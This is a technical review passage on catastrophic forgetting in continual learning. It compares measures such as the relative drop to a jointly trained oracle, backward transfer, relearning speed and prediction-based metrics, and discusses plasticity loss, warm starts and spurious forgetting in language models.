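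Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues argue that forgetting doesn't explain the rest. In the version with comparisons and 20 stored images, the usual formula gives 28.8 points of forgetting over 10 tasks. Some of this comes from the growing number of classes, so they tracked the model's accuracy on the classes of the first $k$ tasks while letting it choose only among those classes. By this measure, which they call cumulative forgetting, the loss was 0.4 points.

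The measure can miss earlier forgetting, because the score on the first five tasks just after the fifth already includes any losses on the first four. It works properly for task 1. Cumulative forgetting can't be negative, so an average of 0.4 over nine values means that task 1 lost at most about 4 points. The network evidently remained able to tell the first ten classes apart. However, it was trained with replay, so the result doesn't show that a network without stored images would forget as little.

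A control experiment in *CroMo-Mixup* (2024), on networks that learn from images without labels, also points to missing comparisons. The experiment split CIFAR-100 into ten parts that each contained all the classes, and cycled through the parts repeatedly to rule out forgetting. This did not produce the shortfall seen in the main experiments, so the paper attributes that shortfall to splitting up the classes.

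### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity, the tendency to learn less well after repeated training, can occur even when a network doesn't need to remember earlier problems. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into a long series of two-way problems, such as cats against houses. They tested the network on each problem right after training on it, so forgetting could not affect the score. The problems were equally hard on average, but the network's accuracy fell from up to 88% early in the series. By the 2,000th problem, it did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler model, or worse.

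Their second experiment is closer to the comparison behind the relative drop. A network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time while still training on all the earlier classes. After each step, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The first network did better up to about 40 classes, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower, even though it could train on every image in the dataset. A growing share of its units had become almost inactive. Randomly resetting a small fraction of the little-used units throughout training removed the gap.

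In the two-part split, loss of plasticity appears as a learning shortfall that grows along the sequence. The loss may also depend on how the tasks are arranged. Liu and Mou (2026) found in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that it was much milder when tasks changed gradually. Standard class sequences switch abruptly, so they are probably close to the worst case.

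The oracle can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of each at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Every model eventually became slower to learn, from the smallest, with 5 million weights, to the largest, with 314 million. The decline began after about

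$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.83}$$

language blocks for a model with $P$ weights. This formula gives 4 or 5 blocks for the smallest model and about 140 for the largest. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The effects were small, however. The largest model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it started to get worse.

They then trained the three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, and these models also became slower to learn Vietnamese. A weakened ability to learn could therefore lower the oracle's accuracy as well in very long runs. The relative drop would then include only the difference between the two networks, so it would understate the total effect.

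### Warm starts

A sequential network begins every task after the first with weights from earlier training, which researchers call a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that a warm start often hurts accuracy, even when the old and new data are alike. They trained a network on a random half of an image dataset and then on the whole dataset, and compared it with one trained on the whole dataset from random weights. The last column below applies the formula for the relative drop to their accuracies.

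| Dataset and optimizer | Fresh start | Warm start | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% | 15% |
| SVHN (house numbers), Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% | 0.1% |

Forgetting can't be the cause of these drops, because the first half of the data stayed in the training set and both halves contained the same kinds of images. Both networks fitted their training data equally well and differed in accuracy only on new images. The damage began after a few passes through the first half.

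Ash and Adams could close the gap with larger learning rates and smaller batches, but the warm-started network then took as long to train as a fresh one, and its final weights had little relation to its starting weights. Shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before each new round of training worked better.

Later work attributes much of this effect to the learning rate. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) trained a network on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then on the full set for 160 passes. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the network performed at the end. But the learning rate fell by 3% after every pass, so after 140 passes on the small set it had dropped from 0.1 to about 0.0014. When Pawlak reset it to 0.1 at the start of the second phase, the gap disappeared. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About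 Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), networks that began with 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 all reached the same final accuracy if the learning rate rose again for the second phase and the overall size of the weights stayed fixed. Without fixing the weights' overall size, part of the gap remained.

These experiments kept the old data in the training set, so they don't show that sequential networks should get a higher learning rate at the start of each task. Without the old data, a higher rate also makes the network overwrite old tasks faster, as in the one-weight example. Reducing forgetting in a sequential run may therefore mean leaving some warm-start damage in place.

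### Help between tasks

Learning one task can help a network with others. On the exploring task of Rolnick and colleagues, the sequential method CLEAR scored 3% below the joint network, but 7% above a network trained on that task alone. Comparing CLEAR only with the joint network would show a small drop, even though CLEAR did better than if it had learned only the exploring task and remembered it perfectly.

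A network trained on all tasks jointly can use each task to improve its features for the others. A network trained sequentially learns its first task without the others, and later training can improve its score on that task only if it happens to move the weights in a useful direction. This rarely happens in practice, according to van de Ven and colleagues.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suspect that this explains much of their remaining 22-point gap. As they stored more images, the network became better at telling apart classes within the same task, even in the version that never compared classes across tasks. They had largely ruled out forgetting, so they attribute the improvement to learning one task helping with others. This evidence is indirect, because a network with all the old images has up to 25 times as many examples of each old class as one with 20 images, and more examples would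 help even if learning one task did nothing for the others. Isolating the help between tasks would require training a separate network on each task, as Rolnick and colleagues did.

### Tests that separate the causes

One simple test is to tell the network at test time which task an image comes from, so that it only has to choose among that task's classes. Chaudhry and colleagues scored their methods both ways:

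| Method and dataset | Task given | Task not given |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 90.3% | 38.0% |
| EWC, MNIST | 99.3% | 55.8% |
| Plain network, CIFAR-100 | 44.4% | 10.2% |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 23.1% |

When EWC is told the task, it makes almost no mistakes on MNIST. It can therefore tell the two digits in each pair apart, and its low score in the harder test, where it isn't told the task, comes from confusing digits in different pairs. But knowing the task also raises the score from guessing, so to calculate a relative drop for the easier test, one should tell the oracle the task too.

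Accuracy without the task is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{right task}) \times P(\text{right class} \mid \text{right task}).$$

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured how often the network's answer belonged to the right task. They found that this rate and the network's accuracy when told the task rose together, so better knowledge of each task seems to help a network identify the task too.

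Another test is to freeze the network's features and fit a new output layer on shuffled data from all tasks. If accuracy returns to the oracle's level, the damage was in the old output layer. If a gap remains, the features are worse. When Hess and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100, the sequential network was still 14% behind the offline one. The test needs the old data, and it can't distinguish knowledge the network already had from knowledge the new layer picked up during refitting.

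ANML's features were frozen during the whole 600-character sequence, and its oracle used the same features. The 10% drop therefore can't come from damaged features. It also can't come from missing cross-task features, since neither network could learn new ones. Refitting the last layer on shuffled characters would remove the entire drop, because the oracle was trained exactly that way.

To test for loss of plasticity, one can train a fresh network on the last task alone, for the same number of updates, and compare its score with $a(T,T)$. If the fresh network does better, the earlier training hindered learning, either because it made the network less able to learn or because the method protected the old weights too strongly. If it does worse, the earlier tasks helped. The two effects can cancel out, as they did for a while in the multilingual models. The test is useless for single-class tasks,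 because a fresh network can score 100% by always naming the one class it has trained on. Testing a copy of the network on held-out material, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese, avoids this problem.

### Overlap or overwriting?

Adding classes can lower a classifier's score on the old ones even if it has forgotten nothing. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training image, so it can't forget. But once it has stored trucks as well as cars, it will label some cars as trucks. *New Metrics for Disambiguating Feature Overlap and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Melton, Brito da Silva and Wunsch, 2026) calls this overshadowing and proposes a way to tell it from forgetting during a single run, without an oracle.

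The Overlap Index measures how much the classes overlap in the inputs or in the network's internal features, and it can be updated as data arrive. The Overshadowing and Forgetting Index combines this overlap with the fall in accuracy on each class to estimate how much of the fall is due to forgetting and how much to overshadowing.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and presented the data either shuffled or one class at a time. When the network was trained one class at a time, forgetting rose with every new class and overshadowing spiked briefly. With shuffled data, forgetting and overshadowing were both smaller and faded or levelled off. The nearest-neighbour classifier showed no forgetting on either dataset, as expected. On CIFAR-10 with the classes in sequence, it showed strong overshadowing that grew as its accuracy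 on old classes fell.

The nearest-neighbour result is a good check on the index because the right answer is known in advance. The neural network has no such check, so it is harder to say whether the index divides the network's losses correctly. For example, Melton and colleagues note that the spikes may come from badly placed class boundaries instead of real overlap.

The index also measures something slightly different from the relative drop. A nearest-neighbour classifier, like GeMCL, has a relative drop of exactly zero from its own oracle, even when its retention forgetting is large. Overlap between classes therefore inflates retention forgetting much more than it inflates the relative drop.

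### Does the cause matter to a user?

One reply is that the whole gap matters to users, whatever caused it. A company that updates its model task by task and ends up 25% below a retrained model won't care whether the missing accuracy was overwritten or never learned. The gap is also harder to game than forgetting alone, because a method that learns almost nothing can have almost no forgetting but will have a large gap. Barusco, Beda and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain*, recommend reporting the gap to joint training next to forgetting for this reason.

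The reply is right about the choice between updating and retraining, but even there the user has to know that the oracle is a realistic alternative. Barusco and colleagues trained systems to spot abnormalities in six kinds of medical images, such as brain scans and chest X-rays. On F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, their sequential method reached 0.85, only 0.01 below joint training. But a separate model for each kind of image scored 0.98. A hospital usually knows whether an image shows a brain or a chest, so it could have used the separate models, though it would have had to store about six times as much data. Compared with that option, its loss from using the sequential method was 0.13.

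Users may also care which tasks suffer. Methods X and Y have the same drop, but X is much worse on the older task, and a user who mainly needs the newest task would prefer X.

The cause of the gap matters most to people who want to shrink it. Resetting unused units or raising the learning rate can help a network that has stopped learning well, but doesn't help it tell apart classes it never compared. Replay does help with those classes, while stronger protection of old weights can make things worse, as with EWC on MNIST.

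Whether the drop is all forgetting also matters for Beaulieu and colleagues' claim about ANML. The last layer may have overwritten what it learned about old characters, or it may never have learned to separate characters that it met thousands of updates apart. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the 10% drop each accounts for.

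## Do other measures of forgetting agree?

The relative drop requires a second network and all of the data at once, and researchers often have neither. Most other measures of forgetting need only the sequentially trained network. They can rank methods differently than the relative drop does, partly because they use different denominators and partly because some detect knowledge that an accuracy test misses.

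### Measures without an oracle

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) introduced a widely used measure called backward transfer:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a(T,j) - a(j,j)\big).$$

Backward transfer is average retention forgetting with the sign reversed, so a large negative value means a lot of forgetting, and a positive value means that later training improved the earlier tasks. Gains and losses cancel in the average, so a network that gains 20 points on one old task and loses 20 on another has a backward transfer of zero. *FreeMOCA* (2026), which presents a malware classification method, separates backward transfer into a positive and a negative part. This helps only if gains and losses are separated before averaging, because they can't be recovered from the average.

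Backward transfer also makes networks that never learned much look good, because they have little to forget. To avoid this in reinforcement learning, *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) normalizes each drop in performance, counts only the tasks that the network learned to a set standard, and reports what share of tasks met that standard.

Graldi and colleagues use a similar normalization in what they call the catastrophic forgetting rate. Write $P_j$ for the network's best score on task $j$ before the end of the sequence. Then

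$$\text{CFr} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\frac{P_j - a(T,j)}{P_j}.$$

In their example, one model falls from 100% to 80% on its first task and another falls from 40% to 30%. The first model loses more percentage points, but its forgetting rate is lower, at 20% compared with 25%.

The rate divides by the network's own earlier score, not the oracle's. If the oracle scores the same on every task, and the sequential network learned each task to exactly that level, then

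$$D = \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{CFr},$$

and the two nearly agree on long sequences. They come apart when the network learns less well than the oracle. In Hidekel and Raviv's digit experiment, the rate is roughly 13% for the spectral method and 24% for LwF, although LwF ended with the higher accuracy.

In class-incremental learning, the rate also includes the accuracy that any network loses as the number of classes grows.

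### Relearning, overlap and interference

Relearning speed compares how long a network takes to master a task the first time with how long it takes to master it again after learning something else. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human forgetting this way in the nineteenth century, and Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the idea to neural networks. The measure requires the old training data and a definition of mastery.

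Robert French proposed a different kind of measure in 1991. He argued that networks forget because different inputs activate the same hidden units. With $g_i(a)$ for the activation of hidden unit $i$ on input $a$, a modern version of his activation overlap is

$$s(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(a)\,g_i(b).$$

It needs no extra training, and researchers can calculate it at any moment. When only the last layer learns, as in ANML, one update on input $b$ changes the score of class $c$ for input $a$ by

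$$\Delta o_c(a) = -\eta\,(p_c - y_c)\; n\, s(a,b),$$

where $p_c$ and $y_c$ are the predicted and correct values for $b$. Overlap can do good as well as harm: if $a$ and $b$ belong to the same class, it is what allows learning one to help with the other.

Pairwise interference measures the harm directly. If $J$ is the network's error, and the network takes one training step on $b$, then

$$PI(a,b) = J(\theta_{t+1}; a) - J(\theta_t; a),$$

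where $\theta$ stands for the weights. In the one-weight example with conflicting tasks, a network that has just learned task A has $w = 1$. One step on B at a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 0.8 and raises the loss on A from 0 to 0.04, so the interference is 0.04. Adding up these changes over every step of task B gives the total rise in the loss on A. Pairwise interference is therefore retention forgetting one step at a time, and it can reveal forgetting within a single task.

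### Four measures, four optimizers

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared retention (accuracy on the first task after learning the second), relearning speed, activation overlap and pairwise interference on four small test beds. In the MNIST test, a network with 100 hidden units learned two digits, then two others, then the first pair again and finally the second pair again. It moved on whenever its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. The Fashion MNIST test did the same with pictures of clothes. In the other two, Mountain Car and Acrobot, a network learned to predict how long a simulated car or double pendulum would take to reach its goal. These two have no separate tasks, so only overlap and interference apply.

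The researchers trained the networks with four optimizers. SGD takes plain gradient steps, momentum adds part of the previous steps, RMSProp rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, and Adam roughly combines momentum and RMSProp. Each optimizer had its own tuned learning rate and ran with 500 random seeds.

The table gives the average number of steps to master the first pair of classes. The ratios are calculated from these averages, and a ratio above 1 means relearning was faster.

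| Optimizer | MNIST, first time | MNIST, again | Ratio | Fashion, first time | Fashion, again | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 105.7 | 52.1 | 2.03 | 58.2 | 75.9 | 0.77 |
| SGD with momentum | 135.9 | 155.0 | 0.88 | 107.5 | 205.3 | 0.52 |
| RMSProp | 60.2 | 49.3 | 1.22 | 36.4 | 80.9 | 0.45 |
| Adam | 83.0 | 136.1 | 0.61 | 59.9 | 153.2 | 0.39 |

On Fashion MNIST, retention was below 0.1% for every optimizer, too low to distinguish them, but relearning speed differed by a factor of two. Relearning speed is the ratio of the steps needed to learn a task the first time to the steps needed to relearn it, so an optimizer can score better by learning slowly at first. On MNIST, SGD got a better ratio than RMSProp for this reason, even though RMSProp relearned the digits in slightly fewer steps.

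These are the rankings, with 1 for the least forgetting and an equals sign for ties:

| Measure | Test bed | SGD | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | MNIST | 2 | 3= | 1 | 3= |
| Relearning | MNIST | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Relearning | Fashion MNIST | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | MNIST | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | Fashion MNIST | 1= | 1= | 3= | 3= |
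| Activation overlap | Mountain Car | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | Acrobot | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairwise interference | MNIST | 1 | 3= | 2 | 3= |
| Pairwise interference | Fashion MNIST | 1= | 3= | 1= | 3= |
| Pairwise interference | Mountain Car | 4 | 1= | 3 | 1= |
| Pairwise interference | Acrobot | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= |

Momentum ranks anywhere from first to last, but Adam and SGD are more consistent. Adam is last or joint last in nine of the eleven rows, and SGD is in the top two in nine, so the advice to prefer SGD where forgetting is likely holds up fairly well. Other comparisons, such as whether RMSProp forgets less than SGD, depend on the measure.

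RMSProp had the best retention on MNIST despite more overlap than SGD, so overlap alone cannot explain forgetting. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting retention and relearning together, and pairwise interference where those two are unavailable. They did not train a network on shuffled data, so their experiment does not show how the relative drop would have ranked the optimizers.

### Hidden or erased?

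Retention and relearning can disagree because a network can keep knowledge after its test score drops, as the addition-facts network did. In one example from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in sequence and tested it on the earlier tasks after each one.

| After training on | Finance (FOMC) | C-STANCE | ScienceQA |
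|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2, FOMC | 71.25% | 37.87% | – |
| Task 5, ScienceQA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 59.34% |
| Task 6, a maths task | 62.41% | 41.79% | 24.50% |
| Task 8, the last | 56.42% | 45.92% | 23.92% |

The finance score fell to zero, then returned to 62% after training on maths, which is unlikely to have taught the model any finance. Scores of exactly zero on two tasks at once suggest that the model was answering in the wrong form, since a model that had only lost knowledge would usually still get some answers right. The measured drop therefore depends heavily on when the model is tested. The average score on the first five tasks rose from 35.6% after task 5 to 48.3% after task 6, so the relative drop from any fixed oracle would have shrunk as the sequence grew. ScienceQA, however, fell to about 24% and stayed there.

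To test whether knowledge survives further training, Zheng and colleagues built a dataset of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about them (Task 0). In Task 1, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new invented people. Within 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

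They then trained copies of the model on half of the Task 0 questions for one pass and tested them on the other half. The two halves shared no facts, so this training could remind the model how to answer without teaching it the answers to the test half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies made during the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy made at the end of Task 1, so by this test only about 4% of the knowledge was lost.

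Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as Task 0 training had, but the gradients for the two tasks pointed in opposite directions, so these steps seem to have undone the earlier alignment. Later steps changed the weights in a very different space, especially in the bottom layers. Freezing those layers raised the final Task 0 accuracy from 11% to 44%, while replaying 20% of the old data instead raised it to 77%.

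Sometimes the knowledge returns without help. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate halves of the possible answers. They then trained it only on new people whose attributes came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

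They explain this with a simpler model, in which the network looks up each fact by a key, a vector that is partly shared by all facts and partly unique. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the shared part, training on new facts moves the internal representation $h_a$ of every old fact at a rate of about

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together, towards the answers in B's half. Their positions relative to each other barely change. The facts are intact, but answers from the wrong half now outscore the right ones.

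Normalization, a standard step that fixes the length of each representation, explains the recovery. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part that identifies each fact. Early on, this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them, the shift interferes, and training reverses it. But smaller movements specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting erosion. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the erosion remained.

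They found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. Recall of old facts recovered after training on arbitrary facts about invented people, but not after training on the manufacturers of real products. Removing the largest component of each weight update restored most of the old facts even in the second case, so a score that never recovers doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

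Evidence from inside networks supports the same conclusion. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) measured how well a new classifier could perform the old task from each layer. Earlier layers kept 100% to 104% of their original accuracy, and almost all the damage was in the final layer and the output stage.

The relative drop includes both hidden and erased knowledge, but the two require very different repairs. Zheng and colleagues brought another Llama model's safety score from 0% back to about 99% with only ten examples of refusing harmful requests.

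### Predictions instead of accuracy

Two recent proposals measure changes in a network's predictions, which can occur without any change in accuracy.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting as inconsistency in a learner's own predictions. If a learner trains on data that it made up itself, the data contain nothing new, so its predictions should stay the same on average. In practice, the test works like this:

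1. Let the network label some inputs by drawing from its own predicted probabilities.
2. Train it on these labels for $k$ steps.
3. Repeat from the same starting point many times, and average the resulting predictions.
4. Measure the distance between this average, $q_k^*$, and the original predictions, $q$.

The distance is the propensity to forget at time $t$,

$$\Gamma_k(t) = \mathcal{D}(q \,\|\, q_k^*).$$

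Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learning always gives zero forgetting. Suppose a Bayesian learner knows nothing about a coin and predicts heads with probability 1/2. After one imagined head it would predict 2/3, and after one imagined tail 1/3, and these average to 1/2. Gradient descent has no such guarantee. Suppose the one-weight network's targets vary around its output with a variance of 1. Training on imagined targets doesn't move the weight on average, but each step moves it randomly. After 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the averaged predictions have a variance of 2.6, up from 1, although the network has trained on no new data.

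In their experiments, the propensity to forget jumped when the task changed, but it was also above zero in ordinary shuffled training. Training was most efficient at an intermediate level of forgetting. So the oracle forgets too, and the relative drop cannot show this because it treats the oracle's performance as zero forgetting. The propensity to forget also has limits as a measure, since its size is not comparable between domains and a network that ignores all new data gets a perfect score of zero.

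Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, use the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each class. In their example, the right answer is the first of four classes. Model A gives the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, while model B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both are wrong, but A only just. Applying their six formulas, which all run from 0 to 1 with higher values better, gives:

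| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the right class | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Confusion margin (1 + that probability − the highest probability) | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Rank of the right class | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rank, logarithmic | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rank, reciprocal | 0.33 | 0 |
| Normalized KL (a capped, rescaled loss) | 0.47 | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues then trained a network with replay on CIFAR-100, 20 classes at a time, and looked at moments when its accuracy on a class was zero. At those moments, the middle half of the confusion margins ran from 0.32 to 0.50, and the median rank score was 0.65. They interpret this as residual knowledge that accuracy doesn't measure.

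These results support a weaker conclusion. The probability the network gave the right class was almost always between 0 and 0.01, so the differences in margin mostly reflect how confident it was in its wrong answers. A rank score of 0.65 means the right class ranked about 36th out of 100, compared with about 50th in a random order. If the ranking includes classes the network has not yet been trained on, which it would rarely predict, even a fully forgotten class could score this well.

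Graded measures are still useful. The researchers chose which classes to replay by how fast each measure was falling. Final accuracy was 41.7% when they used the logarithmic rank, 37.8% when they used accuracy itself, and 36.3% with uniform replay. The ordinary training loss did about as well as the logarithmic rank, at 41.4%, so a relative drop calculated from losses probably captures much of the same information.

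### Which measures to report

| Measure | Question it answers | What it needs besides the sequential run |
|---|---|---|
| Relative drop | How much accuracy did training in sequence cost? | An oracle |
| Backward transfer, forgetting rate | How far have scores on old tasks fallen? | Tests after each task |
| Relearning speed | How quickly can the network master an old task again? | The old training data |
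| Recovery test | Does the network still store the knowledge? | Old-task examples that don't contain the test answers |
| Activation overlap | Do two inputs use the same units? | Nothing |
| Pairwise interference | Does learning one example harm another? | A trial update for each pair |
| Propensity to forget | Does training on nothing new change the predictions? | Many short training runs |
| Rank, margin and confidence | How wrong are the wrong answers? | The output probabilities |

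The relative drop and average retention forgetting, reported with the oracle's accuracy, are usually enough to compare methods. The learning shortfall can then be calculated by subtraction. Without an oracle, the retention and relearning measures are a sensible substitute, but neither penalizes a method for learning badly in the first place, so the final accuracy should be reported too.

Two measures are not enough if the scores are close to zero or swing from one task to the next. When scores are close to zero, as on Fashion MNIST, a loss or a relearning test can still separate the methods. When they swing, as in the finance example, the paper should report scores after every task. Claiming that a network has lost its knowledge, and not just the ability to express it, also requires a recovery test.

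## How does the drop change as the sequence grows?

Adding classes to a sequence changes several things at once. The final test gets harder because there are more labels to choose from. A network of fixed size has to fit more classes into the same features. More updates also pass between training on the early classes and the final test. In the 600-character test, each character takes 15 updates. By the end of a 10-character sequence, an average of about 68 updates have passed since the network last trained on each character. After 600 characters, the average is about 4,500.

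Extra labels and crowded features hurt the oracle too, so its accuracy falls as the sequence grows. Ageing hurts only the sequential copy. As a result, the absolute gap and the relative drop can move in opposite directions, as in these made-up accuracies:

| Classes | Oracle | Sequential | Absolute gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 76% | 19 points | 20% |
| 100 | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 50% |
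| 600 | 30% | 6% | 24 points | 80% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 1.2% | 10.8 points | 90% |

From 100 classes onwards, the gap shrinks while the drop keeps rising. The gap equals the drop times the oracle's accuracy, so once the drop is close to 100% and can rise little further, the gap shrinks as the oracle's accuracy falls. A chart in percentage points would make forgetting appear to ease.

*Formalizing Forgetting* comes close to isolating the effect of ageing. In one experiment, a small network learned six tasks in one pass, each using the same ten handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new way. Increasing the number of images per task from 1,500 to 5,000 lowered its final accuracy from 72.5% to 57.9% and its backward transfer from +3 points to −15.6. The number of tasks, labels and weights stayed the same. Interleaved training would almost certainly have benefited from the extra images,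 so the gap between the two methods probably widened by more than 15 points.

### Drops at more than one length

Several experiments from earlier sections include an oracle at two or more lengths. The drops below are calculated from their accuracies.

| Method | Data | Sequence lengths | Relative drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (Smith and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 5, 10, 20 tasks | 72%, 86%, 92% |
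| Replay, 20 images per class (Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 10, 20 tasks | 39%, 49% |
| Plain network, replay of 200 images (Javed and White) | Omniglot | 50, 100 characters | 2.6%, 49% |
| OML (Javed and White) | Omniglot | 50, 100 characters | 14%, 17% |

The drop rises with length in every row. In the CIFAR-100 rows, the total is always 100 classes, so the oracle hardly changes, and the rise comes from cutting the same data into more pieces. (The oracle in the replay row is a network that kept all its earlier images.)

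On Omniglot, doubling the sequence length greatly increased the drop for replay with a fixed-size store but barely changed the drop for OML. Beaulieu and colleagues measured a 70% drop for OML at 600 characters, but the two teams' set-ups differed too much to combine their results into a single curve.

### The 2020 study at ten lengths

Beaulieu and colleagues tested ten lengths between 10 and 600 characters and searched for the best learning rate at each one. Each point on their curves is therefore a separate run with a rate tuned to its length. A learner that doesn't know its sequence length in advance can't tune this way. If it chose a rate that works well for 50 characters and continued to 600, it would probably do worse than the curves show.

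Among the ordinary networks, the one trained from scratch classified under 3% of its own training images correctly from 50 characters onwards. At 50 characters, naming the last one for every image would score 2%, so its accuracy could hardly fall further. The pretrained network fell below 3% only from 400 characters onwards. Poor generalization to new handwriting can't explain these scores, because they are for images the networks had trained on.

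Full OML did better on new images than one-layer OML for sequences of up to 150 characters, but one-layer OML did better from 300 characters onwards. Testing only up to 150 characters would therefore have favored full OML, which did much worse at 600. A plausible reason is that the second trainable layer helps the network learn each character but also gives later characters more to overwrite.

ANML had the highest accuracy on new images at every length. Even a version of ANML with all its layers trainable beat normal OML on sequences of up to about 100 characters, but it was less accurate than OML on longer ones. The paper plots the oracles' accuracy at each length but gives relative drops only for 600 characters.

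### 500 tasks of new shapes

Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023), in *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, built a generator that can draw new random shapes indefinitely. Their main test had 500 tasks of ten shapes each, with every shape shown in 625 combinations of size, rotation and position. After each task, they measured average accuracy on all tasks so far.

Three methods that penalize changes to the network (EWC, LwF and Synaptic Intelligence) deteriorated rapidly after 10 tasks. Replay with a store of 20,000 images held up for a few dozen tasks. By the end, the store held about four images for each of the 5,000 shapes, and replay's accuracy had dropped considerably, even though it used twice as much computation as the other methods.

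They also tested Learning to Prompt, which trains small added inputs to a large pretrained image model. It scored below 60% on the first task, even after 20 passes through the data, and declined quickly over the next 99 tasks. ANML's frozen features, by contrast, came from other handwritten characters. Freezing a network preserves what it has learned, but that helps only if its features suit the new material.

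Dziadzio and colleagues compare these methods with each other and not with a jointly trained network, so their results don't give a relative drop. Telling 5,000 shapes apart is also harder than telling ten apart, which could explain some of the decline. However, their own method improved as tasks accumulated, so the shapes were still distinguishable. It stores one clean picture of each shape and trains a network to undo an image's rotation, resizing and shift, then picks the closest stored picture. The network learns to undo the same transformations in every task, so later training doesn't conflict with earlier training. After 200 tasks, the researchers added one picture each of 1,000 shapes the network had never trained on, and the method correctly classified 93% of test images of these shapes. Unlike the other methods, it received the true size, rotation and position of every training image.

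Each shape in this test appears in only one task. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) instead studies streams of hundreds or thousands of tasks that repeatedly draw on a limited set of classes. Ordinary networks trained on these streams with plain SGD steadily accumulated knowledge, without any method to prevent forgetting. A longer sequence therefore tends to do harm when the classes are new, but it can help when they return. Work on linear models partly explains why.

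### Two tasks in alternation

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022), the network is a linear model with more weights than it needs for any one task. Many settings of the weights then solve a task perfectly, and training until the loss is zero moves the weights to the nearest of them. For a task with one example $x$ and target $y$, the complete training run amounts to

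$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{y - w \cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\, x .$$

Suppose the model has two weights and starts at zero. Task A requires $w_1 = 1$, and task B requires $w_1 + w_2 = 0$. The solutions to each task form a line, and training projects the weights onto that line:

| After training on | Weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
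| A again | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |
| B again | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.0625 | 0 |

After $k$ rounds of training on A then B, the squared error on A is $4^{-k}$, so it shrinks by a factor of four with each round. Joint training finds the point where the lines cross, (1, −1), and has no error. The error on A is therefore entirely due to the order of training.

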